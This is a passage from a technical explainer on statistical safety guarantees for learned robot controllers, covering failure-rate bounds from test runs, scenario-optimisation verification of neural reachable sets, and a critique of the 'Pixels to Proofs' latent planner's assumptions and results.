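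| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate, no failures seen | The same, one failure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If lifting the bag and resetting the scene takes two minutes, that is 100 hours of testing. A robot that fails once in 1,000 lifts and makes 100 lifts a day still spills a bag every ten days on average.

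The count applies only to the system that was tested. A new nominal policy may propose actions the old one never did, so testing has to start again. If an engineer tests five thresholds and keeps the one with the best record, that record is partly luck, and a fair estimate needs fresh runs.

### Sampling a learned safe set

Simulated runs are much cheaper. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, used them to check safe sets learned by DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for known dynamics. They draw N random states from the learned safe set, simulate the learned safety policy from each, and count the number k that fail. If

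Σ from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N states, and ε is the unsafe share, not an intervention threshold. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the rule for clean runs above. Lin and Bansal obtained the same bound from scenario optimisation, a method for making decisions from random samples, and from conformal prediction. They also proved that split conformal prediction, the kind that uses held-out data, is in general a special case of scenario optimisation.

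Their main example has three Dubins cars that must not collide. The system has nine state variables, too many for a grid-based method. In one learned set, 731 of about 3.7 million simulated starts ended in a collision. Even with β = 10⁻¹⁶, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.026% on the unsafe share. An earlier method by the same researchers could certify only sets in which no sample failed. Tolerating some failures lowered the assured safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%, but raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81.

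The method can measure a learned set but not improve it, so it may certify little or none of a poor one. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no part of the learned set reached the required 99.99%. Lin and Bansal then retrained the value network on the simulated outcomes, giving extra weight to states it had rated too highly, and could certify a volume of 0.19.

The unsafe share applies to states chosen at random, but a filtered robot does not visit states at random. A filter lets the nominal policy continue up to the edge of the safe set, where errors in the value matter most. If all the unsafe states in the example lay in the 1% of the set closest to the edge, 2.6% of the states there would be unsafe. A robot that works near the edge would then be in unsafe states far more than 0.026% of the time.

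The simulations also rely on the true equations of motion, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. An engineer could apply the same formula to a latent filter by starting from recorded images and running the fallback in the world model. The result would certify only how the fallback behaves in the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that sweets stay in the bag, even millions of simulated runs would not reveal the error.

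### Pixels to Proofs

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) tried to use measured prediction errors to derive a safety guarantee for image-based control. Their system, SLS², is a planner that chooses the robot's actions itself, so unlike a filter, it does not protect an arbitrary nominal policy.

The latent state is small, with 10 to 24 numbers in the safety tests, and includes how the encoded image has changed since the previous frame. The team measures the latent predictor's errors on recorded transitions. Conformal calibration then gives an ellipsoid that should contain the next error with probability 1 − δ/T, where T is the number of steps in a plan and δ is the accepted error rate for the whole plan. With δ = 0.1 and ten steps, the error at each step may fall outside its ellipsoid 1% of the time.

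The planner computes how errors of this size would spread along the plan, given the corrections the robot will make along the way, and so obtains a tube around the planned path. It accepts the path only if the whole tube stays on the safe side of a calibrated failure classifier and within the region of familiar latent states.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the latent state and the actions stay inside their tubes for the whole plan. The proof adds up the T chances of an error outside its ellipsoid. It makes three assumptions:

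- The error at each step comes from the same source as the calibration errors, even though the planner now chooses the actions.
- The error ellipsoids that the planner computes along the planned path are large enough for the states the robot actually reaches.
- The corrections work for every allowed error in a linear approximation of the latent model. The proof adds no allowance for the difference between this approximation and the full model.

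The theorem does not cover mistakes by the failure classifier, which has its own calibrated miss rate. The theorem's probability applies only to a single plan of five or ten steps, but the robot replans at every step.

The paper describes the calibration data as held out, but its appendix states that they come from the same expert runs that trained the models. Errors on training data tend to be smaller than errors on new data. The team also calibrated on individual transitions, without the run-level correction that Seo and colleagues use. For the rope-moving task, the listed error level is 0.4. If this is δ, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance that the rope's latent state stays in the tube. If it is the error rate for each step, the errors add up to more than 100% over ten steps, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

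The planner did much better in simulation than you would expect from these numbers. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, based on about 35 runs for each task and method.

| Method | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
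| SLS² | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues' design | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Planner without constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The tubes made a large difference for the cube and the rope, where a planner that treated its predictions as exact often broke the constraint. Nath and colleagues obtained the latent filter's results with their own version of it, and they report that its value function failed to separate safe from unsafe states in the rope task.

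By the rule for clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8% after 35 successes in 35 runs. In the cube task, which had two violations, it could be as high as about 17%. In all three tasks, the simulator labeled failures using a known geometric rule, so the tests did not involve a failure that nobody can write a rule for.

Planning took 0.36 seconds per step for the arm and the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, while the bag filter ran 15 checks a second. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but they used the planner without tubes or safety constraints.
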